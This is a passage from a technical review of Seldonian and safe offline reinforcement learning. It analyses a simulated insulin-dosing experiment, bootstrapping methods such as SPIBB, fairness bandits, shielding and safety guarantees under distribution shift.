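Testing all 27 candidates takes only about 1.8 times as many days overall as searching on a fifth of the data and testing one candidate on the rest. In large samples, each of the 27 candidates' bounds lies about 2.9 standard errors from its average, compared with 1.96 for a single candidate, so the same margin takes 2.2 times as much test data. The overall ratio is lower because the single-candidate design also needs data for its search. Testing all 27 also avoids the risk that a poor search proposes a bad candidate. Thomas and colleagues do not make this comparison, and they list as an open question when each design is better.

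The algorithm is quasi-Seldonian because it uses t bounds, which Thomas and colleagues chose to keep the data requirement practical. The approximation is somewhat doubtful here because each bound for a rectangle uses only about a quarter of the days, or about 19 of the 75 days of records. If severe lows occurred on one day in 20, a sample of 19 days would have a 38 percent chance of including none. The average would then look too good and the spread too small, and both errors make an unsafe rectangle more likely to pass.

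### How the algorithm estimates a rectangle's score

Ordinary importance sampling would give each day inside a rectangle a weight of 4, because the new policy is four times as likely to use those settings, and each day outside a weight of zero. It would then divide the weighted sum of scores by the total number of days. Suppose 14 of 40 days fall inside, and each of those 14 scores −0.1. The estimate is 4 × 14 × (−0.1)/40 = −0.14. It differs from −0.1 only because 14 days fell inside instead of the expected 10.

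*Importance Sampling with Unequal Support* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) removed this source of error. Its estimator discards the days outside the rectangle, divides by the number of days that remain, and adjusts the weights to match. It is unbiased whenever at least one day falls inside. If both policies draw their settings uniformly, as here, every weight becomes 1 and the estimate is the average of the days inside the rectangle.

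The new estimator was tested on an earlier version of the adult#003 problem, with 30 days of data per trial. For the narrowest ranges of $CR$, it did far better than ordinary importance sampling, whose variance approached 0.06 (a standard deviation of about 0.24). That standard deviation is about four times the difference in average return between the best and worst settings in the physician's range, which is only about 0.06.

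At its core, the experiment therefore sorts past days by the settings used and compares their average scores. Thomas and colleagues added a control variate, a prediction of each day's score from a second simulated patient who responds much like adult#003. The best settings for the second patient cause frequent hypoglycaemia in adult#003, so this model could not safely choose the doses, but its predictions remove some of the noise. To get the same benefit with a real patient, researchers would need a comparable model. Without the control variate, the results were similar but somewhat weaker.

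### Results for one patient

Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials, using 5 to 365 days of data. For comparison, they also ran the algorithm without the constraint, so it always returned the rectangle with the highest estimated return. They simulated 500 days under each returned policy to estimate its true performance.

The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that increased the prevalence of low blood glucose. It began returning policies with about a month of data, returned them frequently once it had about 75 days, and always returned one with about 180 days. In the 2017 version, it took 100 to 150 days of data to return policies frequently.

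When it had little data, the unconstrained algorithm often made low blood glucose more common, even though its return penalized low readings. By about 75 days, it was safe in roughly 95 percent of trials. The constrained algorithm began to return policies frequently at about the same point, so the safety test caused little delay. But a user of the unconstrained algorithm would have no way to know when it had reached that point.

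The constraint did not require a higher return, but every policy the constrained algorithm returned also improved on the baseline's average return of −0.1116. Under the baseline, the patient spent 1.02 percent of the time below 70 mg/dL, or about 15 minutes a day, and every returned policy reduced this.

Time with high blood sugar, at or above 180 mg/dL, often increased. Within this range of settings, a change that reduces low blood sugar tends to worsen high blood sugar, and vice versa. According to the supplement, the patient had spent about 50 seconds a day (0.0583 percent) above the limit, and this time stayed under a minute. The increases did not violate the constraint, which covered only low blood sugar.

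### Other constraints and other patients

Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other constraints, using 32 trials instead of 200. One limited the fraction of minutes with blood glucose at or below 70 mg/dL. The algorithm needed more data for this constraint than in the original experiment, probably because most minutes and many days contribute nothing to that measure. Another required the new policy's average return to be no lower than the baseline's. The algorithm satisfied both constraints.

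The third limited the time at or above 180, and the algorithm returned No Solution Found on every trial. Thomas and colleagues checked all 27 rectangles and found that each would either increase the time at or above 180 or lower the average return. They call the algorithm's response ideal behaviour.

It is weaker evidence than that description suggests. The algorithm is allowed to lower the return, so if any of the 27 rectangles satisfied the constraint but had a worse return, it could have been chosen. High readings were also so rare that a year of data might not have been enough to certify a safe rectangle. No Solution Found would have been the likely output whether or not a safe rectangle existed.

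The algorithm had more room to improve with a different starting range, $CR$ between 20 and 30 and $CF$ between 5 and 10, because the baseline there caused more low and high blood sugar. Using little data, the algorithm found policies that reduced both, and none of them made low blood sugar more common.

The last set of trials covered all ten simulated adults, with 32 trials for each combination of adult and constraint. Thomas and colleagues kept the range they had chosen for adult#003, although it was a poor choice for some of the others. The Seldonian algorithm's failure rate stayed well below 5 percent for every adult and every constraint, while the unconstrained algorithm frequently returned harmful policies. Under the constraint on high blood sugar, the Seldonian algorithm usually returned no policy for eight of the ten adults.

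The experiment treats each adult separately, using that person's records and a constraint on that person's blood sugar, so the guarantee applies to the individual patient. Tests of new bolus calculators often show that the average patient benefits, but some patients could still get worse.

### The Seldonian Toolkit's version

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example* repeats the study with free software, so anyone can run it. It uses simglucose, an open-source approximation of the 2008 version of the approved simulator. Many of simglucose's 30 virtual patients reach physically impossible glucose levels within hours under all reasonable settings. The tutorial uses adult#008, whose levels are less volatile, with $CR$ from 5 to 15 and $CF$ from 15 to 25.

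This version searched for a candidate instead of testing a fixed list. At first the algorithm could choose a box of any size inside the physician's range, and it shrank the box until it contained only a few days that happened to be good. Penalising small boxes did not fully prevent this overfitting, so the developers made every candidate a square with a third of the original area and let the algorithm choose only its position. The algorithm used half the days to choose a square and the other half for the safety test.

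In 100 trials at each of ten amounts of data, up to 2,500 days, the constrained algorithm never returned a policy that violated the constraint. The unconstrained version returned such policies with up to 100 days of data. The constrained algorithm returned its first solutions with about 15 days of data, but it needed about 1,000 days, or nearly three years, to return one in every trial.

The earliest solutions rest on very little evidence. The safety test uses seven or eight of the 15 days, and on average only two or three of those fall inside a square covering a third of the area.

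This version is also easier than the original in two ways. First, the constraint compares the new policy with a fixed score of −5.4, which the developers obtained by simulating 5,000 days under the baseline, or almost 14 years of one patient's life. A real test would have to estimate the baseline's score from the same limited records. Second, the objective and the constraint are nearly the same. The baseline's average return was −6.1, of which −5.4 came from low blood sugar, so a policy with a better return would almost always satisfy the constraint too. The Seldonian Toolkit tutorial notes that the two scores are well aligned and warns that the simulator's results may not be precisely realistic.

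### What zero failures implies

An algorithm that sometimes fails can still get through 200 trials without a failure. If it fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Thomas and colleagues do not report these bounds, but anyone can calculate them from the numbers of trials:

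| Trials without a failure | Where | Upper bound on failure rate | Chance of no failures if the true rate were 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | adult#003, main constraint | 1.5% | 0.004% |
| 100 | Toolkit version | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 32 | Other constraints and other adults | 8.9% | 19% |

For adult#003 and the main constraint, the trials are strong evidence that the failure rate is below the promised 5 percent. Each of the 32-trial experiments is weak evidence by itself, because an algorithm that failed exactly 5 percent of the time would complete 32 trials without a failure almost one time in five. The combined results for the ten adults are better evidence about the average patient, but they could hide one patient for whom the algorithm fails more than 5 percent of the time.

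Each bound also applies to only one amount of data, and it counts No Solution Found as a success. With a month of data, the algorithm seldom returned a policy, so it had few chances to return an unsafe one. If, for example, it had returned 10 policies in 200 trials and all 10 were safe, the failure rate among returned policies could still be as high as 26 percent.

The algorithm returned no harmful policies when it used a control variate, which relied on a good model of the patient. Thomas and colleagues report in a footnote that without the control variate it did return some, though with a probability well below the 5 percent limit.

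### Whether the physician's range made it safe

Thomas and colleagues consider and reject the possibility that the results were safe because the algorithm could only return settings within a range that a physician had supposedly approved. The range includes dangerous settings, especially where $CR$ is close to 8.5, and the unconstrained algorithm often caused harm when choosing from the same range. They add that if a physician had already found the best settings, there would be nothing to tune and most algorithms would be safe.

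This answers the objection as far as safety is concerned, but the range did help the algorithm learn quickly. Thomas and colleagues consider values from 5 to 50 for $CR$ and from 1 to 31 for $CF$ reasonable, and the range they used covers less than 1 percent of that area. They selected it after mapping the whole area with tens of thousands of simulated days, which no physician could do for a real patient. If the patient had drawn settings from the whole area, only one day in 432 would have fallen inside a rectangle of the size the algorithm tested. In the experiment, such a rectangle contains about 19 days of data after 75 days. Collecting that many from the whole area would have taken about 22 years.

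The method works only if each candidate contains a good share of the recorded days, but the trials with other adults and with the second starting range show that the starting range does not have to be well placed.

The algorithm's guarantee is to do no worse than a baseline of random draws from the whole range, including its dangerous edge. A physician who chose the middle of the range would set $CR$ to 9.75 and $CF$ to 12.5, very close to the pair that the supplement describes as nearly optimal. The experiment does not compare the returned policies with that choice. Collecting the data would also expose a real patient to months of random settings and the hypoglycaemia they cause.

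### More settings to tune

The 75-day figure depends on having only two settings to tune. Thomas and colleagues do not work out how the figure changes with more. If an algorithm halves the range of each of $d$ settings, a fraction $2^{-d}$ of the recorded days falls inside the smaller region.

| Settings tuned | Share of days inside | Days of data for about 19 inside |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 75 |
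| 3 | 1/8 | 150 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 600 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 19,200 (about 53 years) |

With ten settings, an algorithm could keep a quarter of the days only by narrowing each range to 87 percent of its width, which would hardly change the treatment.

Drawing new settings before each meal would have a similar effect. A day would then count for a rectangle only if all three draws fell inside it, which happens on one day in 64. After 75 days, the average rectangle would contain about one such day. Keeping the same settings all day avoids this loss of data, but the policy can't learn to treat breakfast differently from dinner unless each meal has its own settings, which would increase $d$.

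If only two of ten settings matter much, the algorithm could reduce the problem by testing rectangles that narrow two settings and leave the other eight alone. With 27 rectangles for each of the 45 possible pairs, there would be 1,215 candidates. Dividing $\delta$ among them would take only about 1.8 times as much data as dividing it among 27. The eight untouched settings would still vary from day to day and add noise.

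The algorithm could also work in stages, halving two settings at a time and collecting new data after each change. Ten settings would take five rounds, or a little over a year at 75 days each. But the risks would add up across rounds, so the user would have to set a smaller $\delta$ for each round and wait longer.

Neither remedy would work for a neural network with thousands of weights, because a short list of candidates is unlikely to include a good one. Thomas and colleagues say that an algorithm that searches on one part of the data and tests on another would probably suit such policies better. It would also have to use more conventional importance sampling, which involves long products of importance weights. They see a trade-off between the richer policies this allows and rectangles that a doctor can understand.

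### Distance from clinical use

Thomas and colleagues describe their applications as "intended only as proof of principle" and consider the framework their main contribution. They chose a single patient for the preprint because, they argue, one example is enough to show that ordinary algorithms can cause harm and that a Seldonian algorithm can improve treatment with a realistic amount of data. The experiment shows both, at least in simulation.

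The experiment compared the method only with the same algorithm without its constraint, so it does not show whether the method would improve on existing diabetes technology. Engineers had already built insulin controllers that worked well in clinical use, such as the Medtronic 670G. Another established approach, run-to-run control, adjusts the insulin for each part of the day according to how that part went the day before. Thomas and colleagues present their method as a complement to these controllers. It could, for example, tune how strongly a run-to-run controller responds in a particular patient. In later work on reinforcement learning for insulin dosing, Taku and colleagues (2026) report that a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to predict the value of each possible dose, learned to regulate blood glucose effectively.

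The dose formula is also simpler than clinicians would want, because it ignores insulin still active from earlier injections and both past and planned exercise. A clinical version might also adjust the target and the background insulin, and each addition would give the algorithm more to tune. Thomas and colleagues recommend further simulations with the exact policy, algorithm and constraints intended for patients, including physical activity and a realistic delay before a pump's sensor registers the effect of an injection. Medical experts would also have to decide what to forbid, for example whether to accept slightly more mild hypoglycaemia in return for much less time with high blood sugar.

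## Several constraints and larger decision problems

The insulin experiment placed one constraint at a time on a policy with two settings. Real treatment usually involves more constraints and more settings. A doctor may want to limit low blood sugar, high blood sugar and the total dose of insulin, and may choose differently depending on the patient's condition. Each added constraint is another test that a policy can fail, and dividing the same records among more conditions leaves fewer for each.

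### What an extra constraint costs

Dividing $\delta$ among $n$ constraints, so that they all hold simultaneously with probability $1-\delta$, requires fairly little extra data. With Hoeffding's bound, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to $\ln(n/\delta)$, so when $\delta = 0.05$, two constraints need 23 percent more data than one, and ten need 77 percent more.

The larger difficulty is that one policy must pass every test. Suppose a safe policy has a 90 percent chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, it has an 81 percent chance of passing two tests and a 35 percent chance of passing ten.

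Having several constraints can also shrink the range of policies that pass from more than one side. In insulin dosing, for example, the setting $CR$ is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit covers. If low blood sugar is acceptable only when $CR$ is above 10.0, and high blood sugar only when it is below 10.6, every value in between satisfies both constraints. But a safety test passes a policy only if it clears the limit by a margin. With margins of 0.4 on the $CR$ scale, the first test passes values above 10.4 and the second passes values below 10.2, so no value passes both. Four times as much data would halve the margins, and values between 10.2 and 10.4 would pass.

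Now suppose high blood sugar is acceptable only when $CR$ is below 9.8. The constraints conflict, so more data cannot help. The user sees No Solution Found in both cases. With a short list of candidates, software could detect some conflicts by also computing a lower confidence bound on each $g_i$. If every candidate has at least one lower bound above zero, the data show that no candidate on the list satisfies all the constraints. The extra bounds would need their own share of the permitted error.

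### Fairness constraints on single decisions

In a *contextual bandit* problem, a policy uses information about each person to make one decision about them, and the records show only the result of that decision. A lender, for example, learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) presented RobinHood, an algorithm for such problems, and proved that it is Seldonian. RobinHood accepts several definitions of fairness, and users can write their own. A user could, for instance, limit how much the ratio of false negatives to false positives differs between women and men.

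Metevier and colleagues tested RobinHood on three applications. They ran a user study for a tutoring system, used German credit data for loan approvals, and used records released by the news organisation ProPublica for reoffending. In all three, RobinHood found fair policies that performed about as well as those of other bandit algorithms.

*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that RobinHood is hard to use on large data sets with many features because of its strict guarantee and a search method that treats the problem as a black box. The paper also says that users may lose a lot of performance in return for fairness.

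### Baseline bootstrapping

Importance sampling gives very noisy estimates over long sequences of decisions. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed a method, SPIBB, that uses counts instead. They presented it at a conference in 2019. It applies to problems with a finite number of states and actions, such as a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves from each. The algorithm works as follows:

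1. Count how often each action appears in each state.
2. Build a model of the problem from the records, using the observed frequency of each next state and the average reward.
3. Mark every state-action pair with a count below a threshold $N_\wedge$ as uncertain.
4. For each uncertain pair, copy the baseline policy's probability of taking that action.
5. In each state, give all the remaining probability to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated return in the model.
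6. Recalculate the estimated returns under the new policy, and repeat step 5 until the policy stops changing.

The table shows one state, with invented numbers and a threshold of 10:

| Action | Baseline probability | Times observed | Estimated return | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 50 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 30 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

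Action C looks best, but only four observations support that, so its probability stays at 0.2. Action D looks bad and also keeps its probability. Laroche and colleagues tried a variant that may reduce the probability of actions like D. It has no safety guarantee, but in their experiments it was even safer than the original and usually performed better.

The guarantee for the original version is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's expected return is no more than $\zeta$ below the baseline's, where

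$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \text{(improvement predicted by the model)}$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a return, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Laroche and colleagues treat $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the effective horizon. For a fixed $V_{\max}$, the permitted loss grows in proportion to this horizon, whereas the data needed for importance sampling grow exponentially with it.

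The bounds are called Bayesian because they state the guarantee as a probability about the environment given one data set. But the proof uses error limits that hold for every state and action at once on at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of data sets, so it also gives a Seldonian guarantee, where $g$ measures how far the loss exceeds the first term of $\zeta$.

The formula requires a very large amount of data. For the grid of 25 squares with four moves, with $\gamma = 0.95$, $\delta = 0.05$ and returns between −1 and 1, bringing the first term down to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million observations per pair. With a threshold of 10, the first term is about 181, although no policy can lose more than 2. In practice, researchers choose the threshold by experiment. Copying the baseline still makes the algorithm cautious at thresholds as low as 10, but the formal guarantee doesn't exclude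 any possible loss.

Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets for each of their test problems and measured the average return over all runs and over the worst 1 percent. SPIBB did better on both measures than the earlier methods, including the 2015 improvement algorithm based on importance sampling, which performed best with a permitted error of 90 percent. The results show that SPIBB's bad runs were milder, but they don't show how often the new policy was worse than the baseline.

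SPIBB also needs the baseline's action probabilities, which doctors do not record. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proved that a guarantee relative to the true baseline still holds when the algorithm estimates these probabilities from the data. In the paper's experiments, estimating them reduced performance only slightly.

### Several objectives in one problem

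*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) extended SPIBB to several objectives, each with its own reward. The user gives each objective a weight, and the algorithm maximises the weighted sum. The new policy must also do at least as well as the baseline on every objective, so a poor choice of weights should not make any of them worse. These constraints can always be met together, because the baseline meets them all.

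The extension builds on *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), which allows small changes even where data are scarce. In every state $s$, the new policy $\pi$ must satisfy

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_0(a\mid s)| \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\hat A_k(s,a)\ge 0 \;\text{ for every objective } k$$

The error bound $e(s,a)$ is large for actions that appear rarely, so changing their probabilities uses more of the allowance $\epsilon$. The estimated advantage $\hat A_k(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the baseline's average choice in state $s$ under objective $k$.

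Satija and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no objective falls by more than $\epsilon v_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in any state, where $v_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. This guarantee is also loose, because their experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$, so with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the permitted loss is ten times the largest possible value. At that setting, only the measured failure rates can provide evidence of safety.

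They measured these on random 10 × 10 grids, where a policy has to reach a goal quickly while avoiding pits. A run counted as a failure if the new policy was worse than the baseline on either objective. They used 10 to 2,000 histories and $\delta = 0.1$, with 1,200 runs for each amount of data. Maximising the weighted sum without constraints often failed, even with the most data. Adding only the advantage constraints worked with plenty of data but often failed with little. The full method kept its failure rate below 10 percent for every amount of data, although failures became more common as $\epsilon$ increased.

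Satija and colleagues also built a version that uses importance sampling and gives each of the $d$ objectives an error probability of $\delta/d$. Its failure rate also stayed below 10 percent, but it improved less on the baseline than the bootstrapping version did with a well-tuned $\epsilon$. The algorithm tests ten mixtures of the candidate and the baseline on the same safety data, but the proof of its guarantee divides $\delta$ only among the objectives. The ten tests could therefore push the chance of error above $\delta$, though probably not by much, since the mixtures resemble one another. The algorithm also relies on a t bound, which makes it quasi-Seldonian.

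A further experiment tested both versions with more constraints by adding new kinds of pit, each with its own objective, to 10 random grids. With up to 17 objectives, the bootstrapping version could still improve on the baseline and keep failures below 10 percent for some values of $\epsilon$. Beyond 17, both versions mostly returned the baseline. For the bootstrapping version, a likely reason is that it can change a state's action probabilities only if the model predicts no harm to any objective, and each new objective rules out more changes. Dividing $\delta$ more finely does not explain the result for this version, because its error bounds barely depend on the number of objectives.

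### A test on hospital records

Satija and colleagues also used the records of 20,954 intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states and the doses of fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, into 25 actions. One objective rewarded survival, and the other penalised treatments that appeared fewer than 10 times in the training data. The table shows one set of estimates, averaged over 10 random splits of the data, when the user's weights counted only survival:

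| Policy | Survival score (higher is better) | Rare-treatment score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Weighted sum, no constraints | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Advantage constraints only | 91.6 | 15.2 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Importance sampling version | 66.0 | 13.4 |

Only the last two methods satisfied both constraints. The policy that maximised only survival also gave vasopressors in 562 of the 722 states where clinicians most often gave none, compared with 93 for a policy from multi-objective SPIBB with equal weights.

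These scores come from off-policy evaluation, and some are hard to believe. Survival scores 100 and death scores -100, so an average of 97.7 would mean that nearly 99 percent of patients survive, compared with 86 percent in the records. Satija and colleagues warn that the scores are only a proxy for real performance and that the policies are not ready for use in hospitals.

The experiment does not test a guarantee either. For multi-objective SPIBB, it used a $\delta$ of 1, which permits any failure rate, and an $\epsilon$ tuned on validation data. With equal weights, the chosen $\epsilon$ was so large that the results matched those with no limit on departures from the baseline.

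### Pooling observations

SPIBB counts observations of each state-action pair separately, even when the same chance event affects many pairs. On a slippery grid, for instance, one slip probability may apply to every move. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) lets the user specify which transitions share a probability, and pools their counts. A grid of 25 squares with four moves has 100 state-action pairs. With a threshold of 200 observations per pair, ordinary SPIBB needs 20,000 evenly spread observations before it can change every action, while the pooled version needs 200 in total.

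The second technique requires no data. For each action, it calculates the best result that any sequence of chance events could produce, and it removes the action if that result is worse than what another action is certain to achieve. A more thorough technique proved impractical because one solver took six hours to check a single action on the 25-state grid, and another had not finished after twelve hours.

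The experiments covered five problems with 25 to 1,321 states, using 1,024 random seeds for each. The only constraint was that the new policy not be much worse than the baseline. In some problems, pooling or removing actions reduced the data needed by about two orders of magnitude.

Pooling also made some of the worst results worse, because an error in one shared probability affects every action that depends on it. Raising the threshold reduced this effect. Engelen and colleagues report the average return and the averages over the worst 10 percent and 1 percent of seeds, but not the rate of violations. Every loss they saw stayed within the permitted $\zeta$.

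That is a very weak check, because even the worst possible policy would satisfy the guarantee in the largest problem, 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. A win scores 1 and a loss −1. The opponent chooses one move 40 percent of the time and each of the others 30 percent, so the best policy gains about 0.1 points a round and the worst loses about 0.1. Expected scores over the game differ by at most about 4 points, while the permitted loss was about 41 points with a threshold of 200 and about 19 with a threshold of 1,000.

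### Shielding

SPIBB assumes that the baseline is safe to copy. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) removes this assumption by adding a *shield*, which blocks actions that are too likely to lead to an unsafe state. The user must list the unsafe states, the target states and every possible transition, but not the transition probabilities.

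The algorithm uses Hoeffding's inequality to compute an interval for each transition probability, dividing $\delta$ among all the transitions. It then assumes the worst probabilities within those intervals and calculates, for each action, the chance of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. The shield blocks an action if this chance is at most $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is the user's risk limit. The algorithm also removes blocked actions from the baseline before SPIBB copies it. If no action in a state meets the limit, the shield allows the actions closest to it, and the guarantee does not cover that state.

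With probability at least $1-\delta$, every action that meets the limit under the worst-case calculation also meets it in reality. But the calculation assumes that the policy acts as safely as possible after that action, and it leaves out risks already taken. A policy could therefore take one permitted risk after another. With $\theta = 0.01$, running a risk of nearly 1 percent at each of 20 steps could bring the total risk to about 18 percent.

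The largest test was a simplified Pac-Man game with 118,000 states and four actions. With $\delta = 0.1$ divided among at least 472,000 transitions, an action that appears eight times has a margin of about 1, so its intervals cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Reducing the margin to 0.1 takes about 800 observations. When data are scarce, the shield must therefore rely mainly on the user's list of possible transitions.

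Galesloot and colleagues ran each of four problems 1,000 times for each amount of data. Shielding generally helped most when data were scarce. In Pac-Man, the worst 1 percent of runs with a shield scored better than the average run without one, at every amount of data. On a frozen lake with holes, where a negative score indicates a risk of falling in, the shielded methods almost never produced policies with negative scores. They report these scores, but not how often a policy exceeded the risk limit.

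### Unfamiliar teammates

Zorzi and colleagues test ready-made policies for a robot with unfamiliar teammates. These policies can be neural networks of any size, so the method can handle larger problems. The teammates' action probabilities cancel out of the importance weights, as the terms for the patient's metabolism do in the insulin problem, provided that the teammates behave the same way whatever the robot's policy.

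To reduce noise, the algorithm uses a doubly robust estimate. It builds the model for this estimate from part of the data, by estimating the transition probabilities and identifying each teammate's policy from a list of possible types. The capped bound from 2015 requires nonnegative estimates, but these can be negative, so Zorzi and colleagues add a large enough constant to every estimate and then subtract it from the bound.

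The experiments used three games, each with one constraint and four candidate policies. The first was a coordination game with 10 states and three players, with $\delta = 0.15$ and 20 to 2,000 recorded games. The algorithm never chose a policy that violated the constraint, whereas picking the policy with the highest estimated return led to a violation in 10 to 25 percent of runs. In a two-player version of blackjack, with $\delta = 0.05$, the algorithm needed about 5,000 games to return policies regularly. The t version occasionally chose a bad policy when it had very little data, but the version with the capped bound never did. With ordinary per-decision importance sampling, no policy passed even after 10,000 games.

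The third game, *level-based foraging*, has two players who must cooperate to collect food. The table compares it with the largest problems in the other experiments on sequences of decisions, apart from the hospital records:

| Experiment | State-action pairs | Constraints | δ | Runs per amount of data | Reported violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satija and colleagues, grid | 400 | 2 | 0.1 | 1,200 | Below 10% |
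| Engelen and colleagues, rock-paper-scissors | 3,963 | 1 | 0.05 | 1,024 | No rate given |
| Zorzi and colleagues, blackjack | 8,192 | 1 | 0.05 | 80 | None with the capped bound |
| Zorzi and colleagues, foraging | Over 31,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 30 | None |
| Galesloot and colleagues, Pac-Man | About 472,000 | 2 (safety and return) | 0.1 | 1,000 | No rate given |

Foraging is the largest of these problems for which researchers reported both a guarantee and how often it failed. The constraint set a minimum return. With 10,000 recorded games, the t version returned a policy in about 75 percent of runs and the capped-bound version did so in slightly fewer. Neither ever returned a policy below the minimum, but these 30 runs, like the 32-trial insulin experiments, are too few to confirm the 5 percent limit. The safety test made little difference from about 5,000 games, when the algorithm began to return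 policies regularly, because by then picking the policy with the highest estimated return no longer produced violations either.

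## When the data no longer represent the future

Every guarantee so far assumes that future cases will come from the same distribution as the data. The safety test evaluates a solution on past records, but the user applies it to people later. If people or conditions change in between, a solution can pass a sound test and still behave unacceptably.

Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*, write $g$ for undesirable behaviour under the distribution that produced the data and $g'$ for the same behaviour after deployment. A Seldonian algorithm provides the first of these guarantees, but the user needs the second:

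$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta \quad\text{does not imply}\quad \Pr\big(g'(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The safety guarantee requires the distribution that produced the data to stay the same, although the algorithm does not need to know that distribution. The insulin experiment, for example, relied on a simulated patient whose metabolism never changed, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) assumes that a language model's prompts all come from one source. If the distribution changes, collecting more old records does not help, because they only tighten the bound around an outdated number.

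Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a change of patient can matter. They trained eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, none of them Seldonian, on a single simulated diabetes patient from each age group and type of diabetes, and then tested the policies on other patients. Seven of the algorithms kept the training patients' blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 83 to 89 percent of the time. On unseen patients the figure was 74 to 78 percent, below the target of 80. (The eighth did badly on both.)

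Kwon and colleagues then added a check that runs during treatment. It predicts blood glucose up to two hours ahead and makes a dose less likely if it would take glucose outside safe limits. This raised time in range by up to 14 percentage points. But their guarantee for the check requires the predictions to be reliable for the new patient, which is again an assumption about people outside the data.

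Some assumption about how the world can change is unavoidable, because if it could change in any way, past data would provide no information about a policy's future performance. Each method below assumes a particular kind of change.

### Gradual change

A patient's sensitivity to insulin can drift over months, and a customer's interests can follow the seasons. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, handle such changes by forecasting. Let $\rho(\pi, i)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in episode $i$, for example on day $i$ of treatment. After $k$ episodes, their algorithm aims to ensure that the policy it returns will be at least as good as the baseline $\pi_0$ in a future episode $k+j$:

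$$\Pr\big(\rho(a(D), k+j) \ge \rho(\pi_0, k+j)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Assuming that the environment changes slowly is not enough, because small changes can add up over a long history. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so returns lie between −100 and 100. If the probabilities of the next state shift by a total of only 0.01 from one episode to the next, Chandak and colleagues' bound allows a policy's expected return to change by up to 99.

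They therefore make an assumption about performance directly. Each policy's expected return must follow a smooth curve over time, built from a fixed set of simple curves such as sine waves. The ordinary Seldonian assumption is the special case in which the curve is a horizontal line. The algorithm, SPIN, tests a candidate policy as follows:

1. For each past episode, use importance sampling to estimate what the candidate would have earned.
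2. Fit a curve to these estimates and extend it to the future episode.
3. Flip the sign of each estimate's distance from the curve at random, refit the curve, and repeat many times to see how much the forecast varies by chance. This procedure is called the *wild bootstrap*.
4. Do the same for the baseline. Accept the candidate only if the lower bound on its forecast is above the upper bound on the baseline's, with an error probability of $\delta/2$ for each bound.

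Suppose a candidate policy's return would have fallen steadily from 0.70 on day 1 to 0.50 on day 100, while the baseline earned 0.55 throughout. The candidate's average of 0.60 is higher, so an ordinary safety test with enough data would accept it. A straight-line forecast for day 110 gives 0.48, below the baseline's 0.55, so SPIN would keep the baseline.

Forecasting takes more data than estimating an average. If the estimates are evenly spaced and equally noisy, fitting a sloping line and reading its value on the last recorded day takes about four times as much data as estimating a constant average with the same precision. Forecasting further ahead or fitting a more flexible curve takes even more.

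Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system in which a user's interests change with the seasons. The table shows how often each method chose a policy that was worse than the baseline, when the permitted rate was 5 percent:

| Method | No change | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that assumes no change | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
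| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The ordinary safety test did worst when change was slow. Fast change makes the estimates vary more, which widens the confidence bounds, so the algorithm keeps the baseline more often. When change is slow, the bounds stay narrow but are in the wrong place.

SPIN's failure rate rose slightly above 5 percent at the two higher speeds of change. Its guarantee is exact only in the limit of infinitely many episodes, so the method is quasi-Seldonian. Forecasting made the average improvement over the baseline smaller when nothing changed (0.62 for SPIN, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary method) but larger under slow change (0.28 compared with 0.12).

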